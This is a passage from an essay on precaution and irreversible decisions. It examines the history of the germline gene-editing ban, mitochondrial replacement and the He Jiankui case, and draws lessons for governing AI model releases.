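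Defenders of precaution sometimes answer that the two sides are rarely equal. A blog post from the Center for Progressive Reform, *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing*, compares offshore oil drilling with saving energy and argues that only drilling risks serious and irreversible harm. The argument may be right about oil, but it doesn't help much with open weights, because many people would lose a real benefit if the developer withheld them.

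A better answer distinguishes a permanent loss from a permanent choice. The patient's loss is permanent, but it is already fully included in the first-period benefit of 10 that the company gives up by waiting. Treating the missed diagnosis as a second irreversibility would count it twice. Option value comes from the difference in what the company can do later. If it waits, it can still publish the weights, but if it publishes, it can't take them back.

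This answers the objection only if waiting leaves the choice open, and it may not. A temporary restriction can become permanent if officials expect more blame for allowing a harmful release than for blocking a useful one. If there is a one-in-four chance that the company will never be allowed to publish even a safe model, waiting is worth 6, no more than releasing at once. Waiting also prevents little or no harm if a rival publishes an equally dangerous model in the meantime, and the company still gives up the benefits of its own release.

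The case for waiting also depends on who will make the later decision. *Optimists, Pessimists, and the Precautionary Principle*, which also uses a two-period model, finds that the precautionary principle applies more often when research is better at reducing uncertainty and when the same decision-maker is in charge in both periods. A government that expects its successor to ignore the research has less reason to accept the delay.

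On the other hand, distrust of later decisions can be a reason to adopt a fixed rule. Martimort and Guillouet study a decision-maker who is approaching a tipping point without knowing where it is. When the tipping point is unlikely to come early, decision-makers who can't bind themselves tend to increase the risky activity too quickly, and a precautionary rule imposed at the start can restrain them. A regulator who approves one slightly riskier model release after another could be in a similar position. But the rule would need to specify what evidence would lift the restriction and who is responsible for gathering it, because a delay that nobody uses to learn anything has no option value to offset its drawbacks.

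## The line between somatic and germline editing as a rule

A higher bar for irreversible actions is useful only if people can tell beforehand which actions it covers and someone can enforce it. The ban on germline editing is a good test of both because it is decades old, many countries have adopted it, and it depends on whether an edit's effects last and spread. Its record is mixed. The line was clear enough for lawmakers to write down and for doctors to treat patients without crossing it, but for most of the ban's history nobody knew how to make the edits it prohibited.

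### How scientists and lawmakers drew the line

In *The Human Gene Editing Debate* (2020), the sociologist John Evans traces the rule back to eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children. He writes that some scientists still hoped to improve the human species after the Holocaust had discredited racial eugenics. The discovery of DNA's structure in 1953 suggested that they might do it with chemistry instead of breeding. By about 1970, talk of doing so was alarming the public, and geneticists feared losing their funding.

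Scientists responded by separating the work they wanted to do from the work that frightened people. They drew two lines, one between treating disease and enhancing healthy people, and the other between changing a living patient and changing the species. One of them proposed replacing the term "genetic engineering" with "gene therapy", because the older term made people think of scientists manipulating the future of human life. The scientist Bernard Davis opposed enhancement but not germline editing, which he thought would deal with single-gene diseases more efficiently than treating every new patient. Evans dates the consensus on both lines to the 1980s.

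The germline rule began partly as a way to protect somatic research, and it seems to have worked. In 1980, religious leaders wrote to President Carter about genetic engineering, and a presidential commission answered two years later with a report, *Splicing Life*. *An Elusive Consensus* (Cook-Deegan, 2020) describes the commission as trusting that doctors could put new DNA into a patient's bone marrow without society sliding into *Brave New World*. The National Institutes of Health and the FDA then developed oversight for treatments that cause no inherited changes, and the first review of such a treatment took place in 1988.

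Some leading gene therapists regarded germline editing as premature but not wrong in itself. In 1985 W. French Anderson set three conditions for trying it in people (Hildt, 2016, *Human Germline Interventions*): long experience of safe and effective somatic therapy, animal studies showing that germline methods were reliable and safe, and approval by an informed public. *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment* reports that Anderson and the ethicist John Fletcher also argued that the duty to relieve suffering is a reason to look for germline treatments.

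European law went further. Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention, a 1997 Council of Europe treaty, allows people to modify the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if the aim is not to introduce "any modification in the genome of any descendants". It makes no exception for serious diseases, and better evidence of safety would not lift the ban. But the treaty binds only countries that ratify it, and Britain and the United States have not.

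The United States restricts heritable editing through its annual budget instead. Since the 2016 fiscal year, Congress has barred the FDA from spending money to review research that would make heritable changes to embryos, and without that review no clinical trial can lawfully start. Cook-Deegan writes that legislators inserted this provision quietly, with little debate, and that it is one of the closest things the country has to a policy. It is also easy to revoke, because it lapses unless Congress renews it.

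The bioethicist Françoise Baylis and three colleagues surveyed the world's policies in 2020 and found relevant laws, guidelines or treaties in 96 countries. Of these, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions. No country expressly permitted it.

### From "forbidden until" to "permitted if"

CRISPR turned an academic debate into a practical one. In 2015 Chinese researchers reported using it on human embryos that could not develop normally. An international summit in Washington that December supported laboratory research and somatic treatment, but its organizers called clinical germline editing irresponsible "unless and until" scientists had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate.

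Fourteen months later, a committee of the US National Academies concluded that clinical trials of heritable editing should be permitted under strict criteria. These included a lack of reasonable alternatives and a restriction to genes convincingly linked to serious disease. The National Academies' announcement, *With stringent oversight heritable human genome editing could be allowed*, said that "caution does not mean prohibition". *The trust game* (Braun and Meacham, 2019) interprets this as a change from forbidding germline editing until it meets certain criteria to permitting it if it does.

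The two formulas are logically equivalent if their criteria are the same, since both forbid an edit until it meets them and allow it afterwards. They differ in their presumption, and in this case the criteria changed too. Lowthorp and Darnovsky (2017), in *Reproductive genome editing and the U.S. National Academies Report*, complain that the committee had dropped societal consensus. They work for the Center for Genetics and Society, a California group that campaigns against heritable editing, but they are right that this matters, because scientists can satisfy a safety condition by themselves but need other people's agreement to reach consensus.

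Requiring consensus was a problem because nobody had said how to recognize it. Cook-Deegan notes that in vitro fertilization became widely accepted after a fierce initial debate, while abortion and embryo research remain divisive after many decades. Requiring a consensus that may never form is close to a ban, and if nobody can measure consensus, the decision is left to whoever claims to speak for society.

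Lowthorp also found that one of the committee's criteria was less strict than it seemed. The committee required that couples have no reasonable alternative, which seemed to limit editing to very few people because most at-risk couples can use embryo testing instead. At the report's launch, she asked whether someone with a moral objection to embryo testing would meet the requirement. Robin Lovell-Badge, a committee member, said they would, which would make the number of eligible couples depend on people's beliefs as well as their genes.

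The report did not change any law, although Baylis (2017) observed in *Gene editing technology* that by late 2017 many people were calling for changes to Article 13.

### Consent, lasting errors and a line that is easy to check

Some arguments for the germline rule are much stronger than others. A common one is that descendants can't consent. *Is selecting better than modifying?* (v. Hammerstein, Eggel and Biller-Andorno, 2019) tests this argument by comparing editing with embryo selection, which many countries allow. A child whose parents chose her from several embryos didn't consent to that either.

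They also apply the philosopher Derek Parfit's non-identity problem. If someone exists only because of a decision, it is hard for them to claim that the decision harmed them, because otherwise they would never have lived. This is true of a child whose parents would have transferred the embryo only after an edit. But if the parents would have transferred it anyway, a botched edit leaves the child worse off than she would have been, so she can claim that it harmed her.

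The argument from consent has a further weakness for later generations, because nobody consents to the genes they inherit, edited or not. A woman who inherits a sickle cell mutation because her great-grandparents refused an edit didn't agree to that, so missing consent can't settle which choice they should have made. It does mean that they were taking a risk on behalf of people who, unlike a Casgevy patient, could not weigh it for themselves. That is a reason to demand better evidence, but not obviously a reason for a ban.

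Another argument, that germline errors spread without limit, is right about how long an error may last but misleading about how many people it reaches. With two children per couple, a harmless edit averages one carrier per generation, or about ten over ten generations. If the edit contains an error that leaves carriers with 10% fewer children, the expected number of carriers falls to 0.9 in the next generation, then 0.81 and so on, for a total of nine over all future generations.

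The most worrying errors are those that natural selection hardly removes. These include errors that cause disease only after people have had their children, and errors that do damage only in people who inherit two copies, which could go unnoticed for generations. The number of people affected also depends on how many embryos clinics edit. If 10,000 families received the same faulty edit, there would be 10,000 carriers at the start.

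Critics reply that mutations arise naturally all the time and that human genomes already vary. According to v. Hammerstein and colleagues, an average person's genome differs from the standard reference genome in more than four million places. But people have lived with most of those variants for many generations, which is some evidence that they are tolerable, and there is no such evidence for a new error.

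The strongest practical argument for the germline rule is that people can easily tell which side of the line an action is on. Evans thinks a limit is weak if people can get past it in small steps. If doctors may help patients to die only when their chance of surviving the next year is 10%, it is hard to explain why 11% should be different. There are no such steps between changing a patient and changing the species, because an edit is either inherited or it isn't. The line between treatment and enhancement is much less clear. Many deaf people do not consider deafness a disease, and Braun and Meacham place He Jiankui's attempt to make children resistant to HIV somewhere between the two.

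The line between somatic and germline editing is easy to define but may still be hard to enforce, since a clinic can transfer an edited embryo in secret. Publishing an AI model's weights is also a fairly distinct event, but it is much harder to hide because the purpose is to share them. A regulator would probably notice a banned release sooner than a pregnancy from an edited embryo, though it could do less about the release.

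### Evans's argument that the barrier has fallen

The remaining argument for the rule is that it prevents a slide towards enhancement. Evans pictures the debate as a slippery slope, with curing a sick patient at the top and, at the bottom, a society in which the genes parents choose for their children determine the children's place in life. He thinks one step can make the next more likely, though it doesn't logically commit us to it. For example, scientists who learn to edit blood cells gain knowledge that helps them edit embryos, and the public gets used to the idea of genetically modified people.

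In a 2018 article for The Conversation, *The road to enhancement via human gene editing*, Evans argued that people accepted somatic therapy in the 1970s because they were confident that a "germline wall" would act as a barrier and stop the slide to anything worse. If he was right, the rule made somatic editing acceptable by convincingly forbidding germline editing, and patients now benefit from somatic treatments such as Casgevy.

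Evans distinguishes barriers from "speed bumps", which are conditions that people must meet before going further. Anderson's three conditions were speed bumps, and so were the two that the 2015 summit adopted. A barrier depends on people believing that some acts are wrong even if circumstances change.

Evans argues that a barrier holds only while the values people bring to the debate condemn everything beyond it. Many early participants were theologians who objected to remaking human nature at all. Most of them later left the debate, and the bioethicists who came to dominate it cared more about relieving suffering, avoiding harm and respecting people's choices. Relieving suffering is as much a reason to correct a disease gene in an embryo as in a patient. After CRISPR arrived, scientific groups defended the line mostly on safety grounds, a defense that weakens as the methods improve.

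Evans concludes in *Setting ethical limits on human gene editing* (2021) that the barrier between somatic and germline editing is now ineffective and that nothing has replaced it. *Are we ready?* (Ricks, 2021) quotes his claim that the distinction "has lost its power" in mainstream American and British bioethics. Evans's evidence includes the reaction to He Jiankui's experiment. The leaders of the 2018 summit condemned it, but in Evans's view they implicitly agreed with He that germline editing is acceptable in principle if it is safe and protects the people involved.

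This claim is about what academics and official advisers think, and it may be right about them. Evans counts a barrier as fallen when most participants in the debate agree that it has. But dozens of countries still had laws against germline editing in 2020. Evans would answer that bioethical debate influences what scientists and eventually legislators do, and he points out that He Jiankui cited the National Academies' 2017 report to justify himself.

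Germline editing was impossible for most of the rule's fifty years, which is a bigger problem for treating the rule as a long success that recently failed. Evans himself left the subject after publishing a book on it in 2002, because he thought it would always be impossible. Those years are weak evidence of whether people will keep to a ban once they are able and tempted to break it. CRISPR became available in the early 2010s, and by 2017 the National Academies were setting out conditions for clinical trials. Among expert advisers, then, the barrier lasted about five years once crossing it became a serious prospect.

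Evans wants a new barrier further down the slope. He considers the 2017 committee's line between disease and enhancement too vague to hold, and the committee conceded that the boundaries of enhancement are blurry. His book proposes letting parents edit a child to raise a trait to the population median, but no higher. He defends this limit as fair because it would let people overcome a genetic disadvantage without letting anyone buy an advantage.

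Setting the limit at the median has the technical merit that the limit would not rise as people used it. Suppose five people score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on some trait. If the lowest two rise to the median of 3, the median is still 3, but the average goes up from 3 to 3.6, so a limit set at the average would rise too. Regulators would still have to decide which population to measure and how, and many traits depend on numerous genes that nobody can yet edit reliably.

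Evans's proposal also gives up the original basis of the rule, because it concerns advantage rather than whether an edit lasts or spreads. In 2020, the National Academies and the Royal Society recommended that edits introduce only common variants known to be harmless. This limit stays closer to the original concern and is easier to check, because a laboratory can look up how common a variant is. But they proposed it only for the first uses, so it is a speed bump in Evans's sense.

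### Whether heritability matters in itself

Other writers think the line was never morally important. v. Hammerstein and colleagues compare germline editing with embryo selection on consent, human dignity, discrimination against disabled people and the risk of a slippery slope, and find no fundamental difference. Both methods change which gene variants later generations inherit. Selection also involves discarding embryos, and European societies of genetics and reproductive medicine have suggested that editing might be preferable on some moral views because it treats an embryo instead of choosing another.

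*The Ethics of Germline Gene Editing* (Gyngell, Douglas and Savulescu, 2016) concludes that the moral case for pursuing germline editing to prevent disease is stronger than the case against it. The legal scholar Kerry Lynn Macintosh attributes much of the opposition to psychological essentialism, the intuition that living things have a hidden essence, which an edit might corrupt. If she is right, people object to editing embryos partly because of what they imagine it does to the child's nature, and the effects on descendants are not their main concern.

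Explaining why people hold a belief doesn't show that the belief is false, however, and there are practical reasons to treat editing differently. Hildt replies that embryo testing already helps most of the couples who might want editing, so editing would add little benefit. But in about 19% of cases, according to v. Hammerstein and colleagues, in vitro fertilization produces only one viable embryo, so there are no others to choose from.

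The comparison with selection also depends on editing becoming as safe as selection, which v. Hammerstein and colleagues assume for the sake of argument while acknowledging that it may not be as safe yet. If a clinic misreads an embryo test, the child may inherit a disease variant that was already in the family. A failed edit could delete a large piece of a chromosome, a change that perhaps no living person has had, and the child could pass it on.

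The critics therefore seem right that heritability alone is not objectionable, since selection also affects what descendants inherit. But heritability does make an unfamiliar error more serious, because more people may have to live with it before anyone understands it. This would justify special caution about heritable changes that nobody has observed in living people, which is a narrower rule than a ban on every germline edit.

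Even v. Hammerstein and colleagues want to pause clinical use until there are laws to prevent non-medical enhancement. Lowthorp and Darnovsky's organization doubts that such laws would work, and predicts that if any germline editing becomes legal, it will probably escape regulation and lead to a market in enhancement. Some countries have already allowed a treatment that comes closest to testing that prediction.

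### Mitochondrial replacement

Mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy, have a small amount of their own DNA, separate from the DNA in the nucleus, and children inherit it from their mothers. A woman whose mitochondria carry a harmful mutation may pass it to all her children, and Noema's *The Ethics And Potential Of Editing Humans* gives this as a case in which embryo testing can't help. In mitochondrial replacement, doctors take the nuclear DNA from the mother's egg, before or after fertilization, and put it into a donor's egg that has healthy mitochondria and no nucleus. The change is heritable because a girl born this way can pass the donor's mitochondria to her children.

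The British Parliament approved mitochondrial donation in 2015. The government accepted that the treatment altered the germline, but adopted a working definition of "genetic modification" that covered only nuclear DNA. Britain could then license one kind of heritable change while keeping its ban on heritable editing. In July 2025, doctors in Newcastle reported that eight children, four girls and four boys, had been born after the treatment.

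Britain's experience counts somewhat against the slippery-slope argument. The regulator approves each case individually, and ten years after Parliament's vote the country still prohibited editing the nuclear DNA of embryos that will become children. Elsewhere, the treatment has escaped regulation, as predicted. Emma McDonald Kennedy's summary (November 2026) of an investigation by the news site STAT describes clinics in unregulated countries that routinely offer it to foreign patients. Doctors have long promoted it for uses beyond mitochondrial disease, without evidence that it works. A strong regulator can apparently keep an exception narrow, but its rules don't bind clinics in other countries.

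### Transferring only male embryos

In 2016, a panel of the US National Academies, advising the FDA, proposed that doctors transfer only male embryos in the first trials of mitochondrial replacement, so that the change would not be heritable. A father's mitochondria do not normally survive in the embryo. A boy born after the treatment would therefore have the donor's mitochondria for life, but his children would get theirs from their mother. Like a somatic edit, the change would be permanent but not inherited, even though doctors had made it at the start of his development.

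The panel thought the FDA could later consider female embryos if the treatment proved safe and effective in boys, animal studies showed that it was safe across generations, and the decision fit the outcome of public and scientific debate about heritable changes. Trials in boys would show whether the treatment harmed the children themselves, while leaving open the choice about their descendants. This is close to the economists' advice to learn from a limited trial before making an irreversible commitment.

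The proposal shows that doctors can alter an embryo, and so change a person for life, without changing that person's descendants. The panel saw inheritance as a reason for caution in addition to the ordinary risks to the child. But the restriction to male embryos would not protect the boys, who would bear the risks of an experimental treatment they hadn't agreed to. A trial in boys also could not show how the donated mitochondria affect later generations.

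The restriction would also make the treatment less likely to succeed. Doctors would have to find out each embryo's sex, normally by removing a few cells, and set aside about half of them. A woman with only one viable embryo would have a roughly even chance of having none to transfer. Some people also object to choosing embryos by sex for any reason. Britain imposed no such restriction, and half of the Newcastle children are girls.

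No American trial has tested the idea. The budget provision refers to embryos with "a heritable genetic modification". A trial limited to boys would be designed to avoid such a modification, but the FDA has interpreted the provision as ruling out mitochondrial replacement in general.

The male-embryo proposal relies on the fact that men rarely pass on their mitochondria. Both sons and daughters can pass on an edit to most of the nuclear DNA, so choosing male embryos would not contain it. Open-weight models also have no natural limit on their spread.

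### Somatic treatments that might reach eggs or sperm

Somatic treatments are also less clearly separated from the germline than they appear. With Casgevy, doctors edit the patient's cells outside the body, so the editing tool has little opportunity to reach the reproductive organs. Other treatments put genes or editing tools directly into the body, where they can spread beyond the organ being treated. In 2001, researchers testing a gene therapy for hemophilia found traces of the virus that carried the new gene in the semen of a man whose liver they had treated. The traces later disappeared.

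Article 13 bases its ban on the aim of an intervention. According to the convention's explanatory report, the ban does not cover somatic treatments, such as radiotherapy and chemotherapy, that have unwanted side effects on reproductive cells. This is sensible, since a ban on every treatment that might alter sperm would rule out much of cancer medicine. But a descendant is in the same position whether the inherited edit was accidental or deliberate.

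For these treatments, regulators have to decide how small the chance of a heritable change must be and how much evidence they need that it is that small. The germline rule therefore also involves distinctions like the one between a 10% and an 11% chance, which Evans uses to illustrate a weak barrier.

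## He Jiankui's gene-edited babies and the responses

In November 2018, the organizers of the second international summit on gene editing arrived in Hong Kong and learned that one of their speakers had already made gene-edited babies. He Jiankui, of the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, had edited embryos that became twin girls, born about a month earlier. A court later revealed a third child. Baltimore and Lovell-Badge, two of the organizers, write that they knew nothing of the experiment when they invited him.

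No one besides He Jiankui is known to have broken the rule against heritable editing. His case is therefore the best evidence of what such a rule can achieve once people are able to break it.

### What He did

He used CRISPR to try to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The twins' father had HIV, but clinics can already keep a father from passing on the virus by washing his sperm, so the edit could only help the girls avoid infection later in life. Some people are born with a 32-letter deletion in CCR5 that makes them resistant to most strains of HIV. The data He presented in Hong Kong showed different changes, which nobody had studied in a living person. One twin had changes in both copies of the gene, but the other had changes in only one copy, which probably gave her little protection.

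The experiment could have produced little knowledge. In *Lessons From the He Jiankui Incident* (*Issues in Science and Technology*), the Chinese bioethicists Qiu, Lei and Zhai point out that if the twins never catch HIV, nobody will know whether the edit protected them. The edit may also have made them more vulnerable to other infections, or it may affect their own children. Qiu and colleagues argue that the parents couldn't give valid informed consent because nobody could tell them how large these risks were.

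### A prohibition without a penalty

China had already prohibited what He did. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) traces the prohibition to ethical guidelines that two ministries issued in 2003. But the guidelines specified no criminal charge or sentence for violations. Each institution's own ethics committee reviewed its research, and the committee's members often held other posts there and had no relevant training. In He's case, the committee did not comply with the regulations.

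He also maintained that he had met the standards that the National Academies' committee set out in 2017, according to Scientific American's *CRISPR-Edited Babies Arrived, and Regulators Are Still Racing to Catch Up*. But those standards required that the editing address a serious disease and that there be no reasonable alternative. His experiment met neither condition, because the usual form of CCR5 causes no disease and there are many other ways to avoid HIV.

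His claim was wrong, but it exposed a weakness in the guidance. The committee had described when heritable editing might be acceptable, but no regulator was checking whether He's experiment qualified. If a rule permits an action under certain conditions, someone other than the person who wants to act has to decide whether those conditions are met.

### The people who knew

He Jiankui's experiment was less secret than it seemed. *How Should Science Respond to CRISPR'd Babies?* (Greely, 2019) names seven academics, most of them at American universities, who had talked with He about editing human embryos. All seven said they had discouraged him. Several suspected he might go ahead anyway, and a few knew about the pregnancy months before the announcement. According to Greely, a law professor at Stanford, none of them reported it.

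One of the seven, the Stanford scientist Matthew Porteus, said he had thought about telling someone but didn't know where to go. A scientist who suspects a colleague at the same university can speak to the dean, but it is much less clear whom a scientist in California should tell about a laboratory in Shenzhen. Scientists also have good reasons to keep confidences, since they could not discuss unpublished work if they expected colleagues to repeat it. Those who do report a colleague risk lawsuits and damage to their own reputations.

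Greely is largely convinced that scientists should have a duty to report dangerous, unethical or illegal research. He leaves open how sure they would have to be and who would sort serious reports from the complaints of jealous rivals.

The timing of a report would have mattered as much as the channel. A phone call to the right official might have stopped He before he transferred the embryos, but once the pregnancy had begun, nobody who learned of it had an acceptable way to undo what he had done.

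### Condemnation and the dispute over a moratorium

On the day the news broke, 122 Chinese scientists signed a statement condemning He, and hundreds more signed over the next few days. The summit's organizers let him present his work to about 400 people in the hall and more than a million online. Baltimore, who chaired the summit, then called the experiment irresponsible and said, "There has been a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community." The 2015 summit's statement had not stopped He, but it allowed the organizers to judge him immediately by an agreed standard.

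In their closing statement, the organizers repeated that clinical use was irresponsible and said it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards clinical trials. Finneran (2019) reports that they also asked for a permanent international forum on gene editing. Greely objected that the statement had dropped broad societal consensus as a condition. He sees a strong case for a few uses of germline editing if it proves safe, but thinks the public has to accept it first. He feared people would conclude that scientists meant to decide by themselves.

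In March 2019, Eric Lander, Emmanuelle Charpentier, Feng Zhang and others called in *Nature* for a moratorium on the clinical use of germline editing. They wanted countries to agree voluntarily not to allow it for a fixed period, perhaps five years. A country that later wanted to go ahead would first hold a public discussion for perhaps two years and determine whether its society broadly agreed. Laboratory research and somatic treatment could continue. The US National Institutes of Health supported the call.

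Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of CRISPR editing, opposed a moratorium because she thought the word implied that people would stop discussing the subject. This objection seems weak, since the proposal required public discussion. Margaret Hamburg, who co-chaired a World Health Organization (WHO) advisory committee, raised a harder objection when she asked who had the authority to impose a moratorium, how they would enforce it and how they would know when to end it.

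Greely considered the demand partly political theater, since heritable editing was already illegal in the United States, Britain, most of Europe and apparently China. Kaan, Xafis and colleagues, in *Germline genome editing* (2021), add that researchers could move to countries with looser rules. They doubt a treaty would do better, because states can refuse to sign and can usually withdraw later. They put more trust in a consensus among scientists that journals and other institutions could help enforce.

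Moratoriums have worked before. In 1974, biologists agreed to stop many experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until a conference at Asilomar, California, could draft safety rules about a year later. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organization RAND, attributes that success to a small community that shared the same norms and faced a narrow technical question. Heritable editing involves more people and larger commercial interests, and no experiment can settle the ethical disagreements about it.

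No global moratorium followed, but publicity may have helped prevent another attempt. In June 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced that he also planned to create babies resistant to HIV. The next month, the head of the WHO asked regulators everywhere to allow no further work of this kind until they had considered its implications. By October, Rebrikov was saying he would wait for approval from the Russian health ministry, and Zou and colleagues report that he never got it. Regulators had time to respond because Rebrikov, unlike He, had announced his plan beforehand.

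### Punishment and new laws in China

In December 2019, a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison for practicing medicine without a license. It also fined him three million yuan, about $430,000 at the time, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*. Heritable editing was not a specific offense in China, so a licensed doctor who did the same thing might have been harder to convict.

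China has since closed that gap. In 2020 it added an article on research with human genes and embryos to its Civil Code and criminalized the illegal editing and cloning of embryos. New rules in 2023 extended ethical review to more kinds of research. In guidelines issued in July 2024, a national ethics committee called any clinical research on heritable editing irresponsible and forbade it for now. Its conditions for lifting the ban closely follow those of the 2015 summit.

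A scientists' statement that had no legal force when He ignored it has therefore shaped official policy in China, where he worked. This influence is perhaps better evidence of the value of such statements than the absence of further gene-edited births, although Baltimore and Lovell-Badge make only modest claims for them. Enforcement could still be a problem. Zou and colleagues complain that the responsibilities of several Chinese agencies overlap and that the government has not revised its rules for fertility treatment since 2001.

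Greely wanted scientists to ruin He's career for a long time, as a warning to others. Greely cites Martin Cline, an American researcher who lost positions and grants after attempting gene therapy without approval in 1980. Prison does not seem to have discouraged He. Stein (2025) reports in *The quest to create genetically modified babies is getting a reboot* that He went from repentant to defiant after his release and vowed to resume his work. Ostracism works best on people who need journals, universities and public grants, so it may do less to deter a company with private investors.

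### International standards since 2020

The National Academies and the Royal Society responded with a 2020 report that limited any first uses of heritable editing to common variants known to be harmless. He's edits would have failed that requirement. The WHO's advisory committee published a framework in 2021. *Artificial Intelligence for CRISPR Guide RNA Design* (2025) describes the framework as recommending a continued moratorium, but Vermeer finds that neither it nor the 2020 report recommended one, and that both proposed ways to govern the technology.

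Two of the WHO committee's proposals addressed what had gone wrong in 2018. One was an international registry of gene-editing trials. A registry can't reveal an experiment that a scientist hides, but if journals and funders insist on registration, a hidden experiment is harder to fund or publish. The other was a confidential channel, which Porteus had lacked, for reporting suspected illegal, unethical or unsafe research.

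The third summit, held in London in 2023, concluded that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time" because neither the safety standards nor the governance was in place. In May 2025, two societies for cell and gene therapy and an industry group called for a ten-year international moratorium. Their members develop somatic treatments, so they had a professional interest in keeping somatic editing separate from heritable editing, much as geneticists did in the 1970s.

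### What to do for the children

None of these measures could change the children's genes. In 2022, Qiu and Lei proposed that the Chinese government set up a center to look after all three. Doctors would sequence their genomes regularly to look for harmful changes, and He Jiankui and his university would share responsibility for their care. Critics worried about lifelong surveillance of people who had not agreed to be edited or monitored.

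The conflict is difficult because monitoring might help doctors treat the children but would also give other scientists the evidence that He's experiment was supposed to produce. Scientists' interest in that evidence could easily outweigh a child's interest in privacy. The center could treat an illness caused by the edits, but nothing it learned would let it restore the original genes in every cell.

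### Whether restraint has held

The three children born from He's experiment remain the only publicly known cases, but research on embryos is advancing. In June 2026, Kathy Niakan's group at Cambridge published a study by Bower and colleagues that used base editing to find out what the NANOG gene does. When they disabled the gene, the embryos could not form the cells that later become the body. Niakan's group had earlier found that conventional CRISPR damaged chromosomes in embryos, and had concluded that nobody should use it to correct genes in embryos. The university says that base editing might one day prevent inherited conditions such as cystic fibrosis, after much more testing, public debate and a change in British law.

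Dieter Egli's group at Columbia chose targets closer to medicine, editing a gene that regulates cholesterol and two genes for fetal hemoglobin. In a preprint public by June 2026, the group reported few small unintended changes and no large deletions. But most of the edited embryos were mosaics, and embryos survived only when the researchers delivered the editing tool as a protein; with RNA, they stopped developing.

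Some scientists thought the preprint broke an unwritten rule. Alexis Komor, of the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American that a "gentleman's agreement" had limited embryo editing in American university laboratories and that the Columbia team may have broken it. Egli disagreed that his work opened the way to enhancement. He pointed out that the method had proved toxic, and that nothing could justify that toxicity without a medical need.

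The United States also has limited control over this research. Congress bars federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos, so scientists turn to other sources. Egli's funders included the company Genomic Prediction. Universities usually put such work through ethical review anyway, as Columbia did, but no law requires it. A funding ban can therefore leave research outside the rules for federally funded work.

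In August 2025, the entrepreneur Cathy Tie told NPR (2025) about her plans for Manhattan Project, the first company to say publicly that it would try to create gene-edited babies. It closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, according to Undark (2026), and Tie started another company, Origin Genomics. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports that by September, Origin was testing its technology on cells in New York and hoped to show that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks.

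WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil* reports that another company, Bootstrap Bio, has shut down. A third, Preventive, has been looking for places to work abroad, including the United Arab Emirates, which is the migration that Kaan and colleagues feared. However, USC's *Build-A-Baby* quotes Preventive's founder as saying that the company is still doing preclinical research.

Success with somatic editing may increase demand for germline editing because, as KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* notes, treated patients can still pass their mutations to their children. Opponents are trying to keep germline editing from becoming respectable. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* criticized the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, for inviting Tie to a public debate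 in April 2026.

After the Columbia preprint, the biologist Paul Knoepfler renewed his call for a temporary moratorium on heritable editing. His proposal in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* (2026) would still allow laboratory work like Egli's. So the limit on starting pregnancies with edited embryos has apparently held for eight years, while the informal limits on research that comes close to it have weakened.

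### Whether a safety argument expires

In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted", which leaves room to relax the ban later. This is reasonable if safety is the only objection, because a ban justified by safety should weaken as the technique becomes safer.

But studying embryos can't show that heritable editing is safe. Krishanu Saha, a biomedical engineer at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, says that real evidence of safety would involve a birth and long-term follow-up of the child. He adds that some people already treat the twins as evidence, because nobody has reported a problem with their health.

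Three children are far too few to support that conclusion. Even if an edit seriously harmed 60% of the children who received it, all three would escape harm about 6% of the time. To rule out a harm rate of one in 100 with the usual 95% confidence, researchers would need to follow about 300 children and find no serious harm in any of them, and they would still know almost nothing about the next generation.

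This is an extreme form of the problem of dependent learning, because the missing evidence comes only from doing what the rule forbids. If regulators require that evidence before lifting the ban, the ban is permanent. If they accept embryo studies instead, they will eventually have to allow a first trial on children without knowing that it is safe. Better editing tools reduce the risk, but someone still has to decide when the remaining risk is acceptable and on whose behalf to take it.

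That decision is partly ethical, and scientific bodies have tended to leave the ethical part to others. Vermeer cites the legal scholar Valerie Bonham, who observed that discussing safety often becomes a way to avoid harder questions. A government that objects to enhancement, or thinks the public should consent first, would do better to put those reasons in its law from the start. Otherwise its opponents can reasonably say that its objections no longer apply once a base editor is good enough.

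### What carries over to AI

Vermeer compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Like genetic engineers, AI researchers have often warned about their own work. But genetic engineering nearly always involves something physical, such as cells or patients, that strict laws already cover, and genetic engineers agreed more about the risks. Vermeer concludes that a moratorium on AI research is unlikely to succeed without such agreement, and notes that many signatories of a 2023 open letter calling for a pause ignored that call themselves.

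For AI that is dangerous but cheap to develop, Vermeer suggests something like the governance of genetic engineering, in which trusted institutions help researchers agree on norms. The He case makes this approach seem doubtful. Those institutions existed in 2018, and the norms were clear, but one determined person ignored them. If a single breach would do very serious harm, norms need to be backed by an enforceable rule.

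AI regulators have an advantage at first, because very few companies can afford to train a leading model, whereas many fertility laboratories could attempt what He did. But if a company publishes its model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can use the model. AI may also increase the number of people who can edit genes. *CRISPR-GPT for Agentic Automation of Gene-editing Experiments* (2024) describes an AI assistant that helps users design such experiments. Before they edit human tissue, it shows them a warning, a link to a call for a moratorium on heritable editing, and a prompt to confirm that they have read it. This might stop a careless user, but it might not have stopped He, who already knew about the norm.

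Outsiders can see a release of weights but not the decisions that lead to it. As in He's case, colleagues are the people most likely to know of a reckless plan, so employees of AI companies need somewhere to report one and protection when they do. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) proposes requiring explicit, recorded human authorization before an AI system makes an irreversible intervention or anyone releases an agent that can modify itself. The record would show who was responsible, but the requirement would prevent little if the person who wanted to act could also approve the action, as the failure of the ethics committee in He's case suggests.

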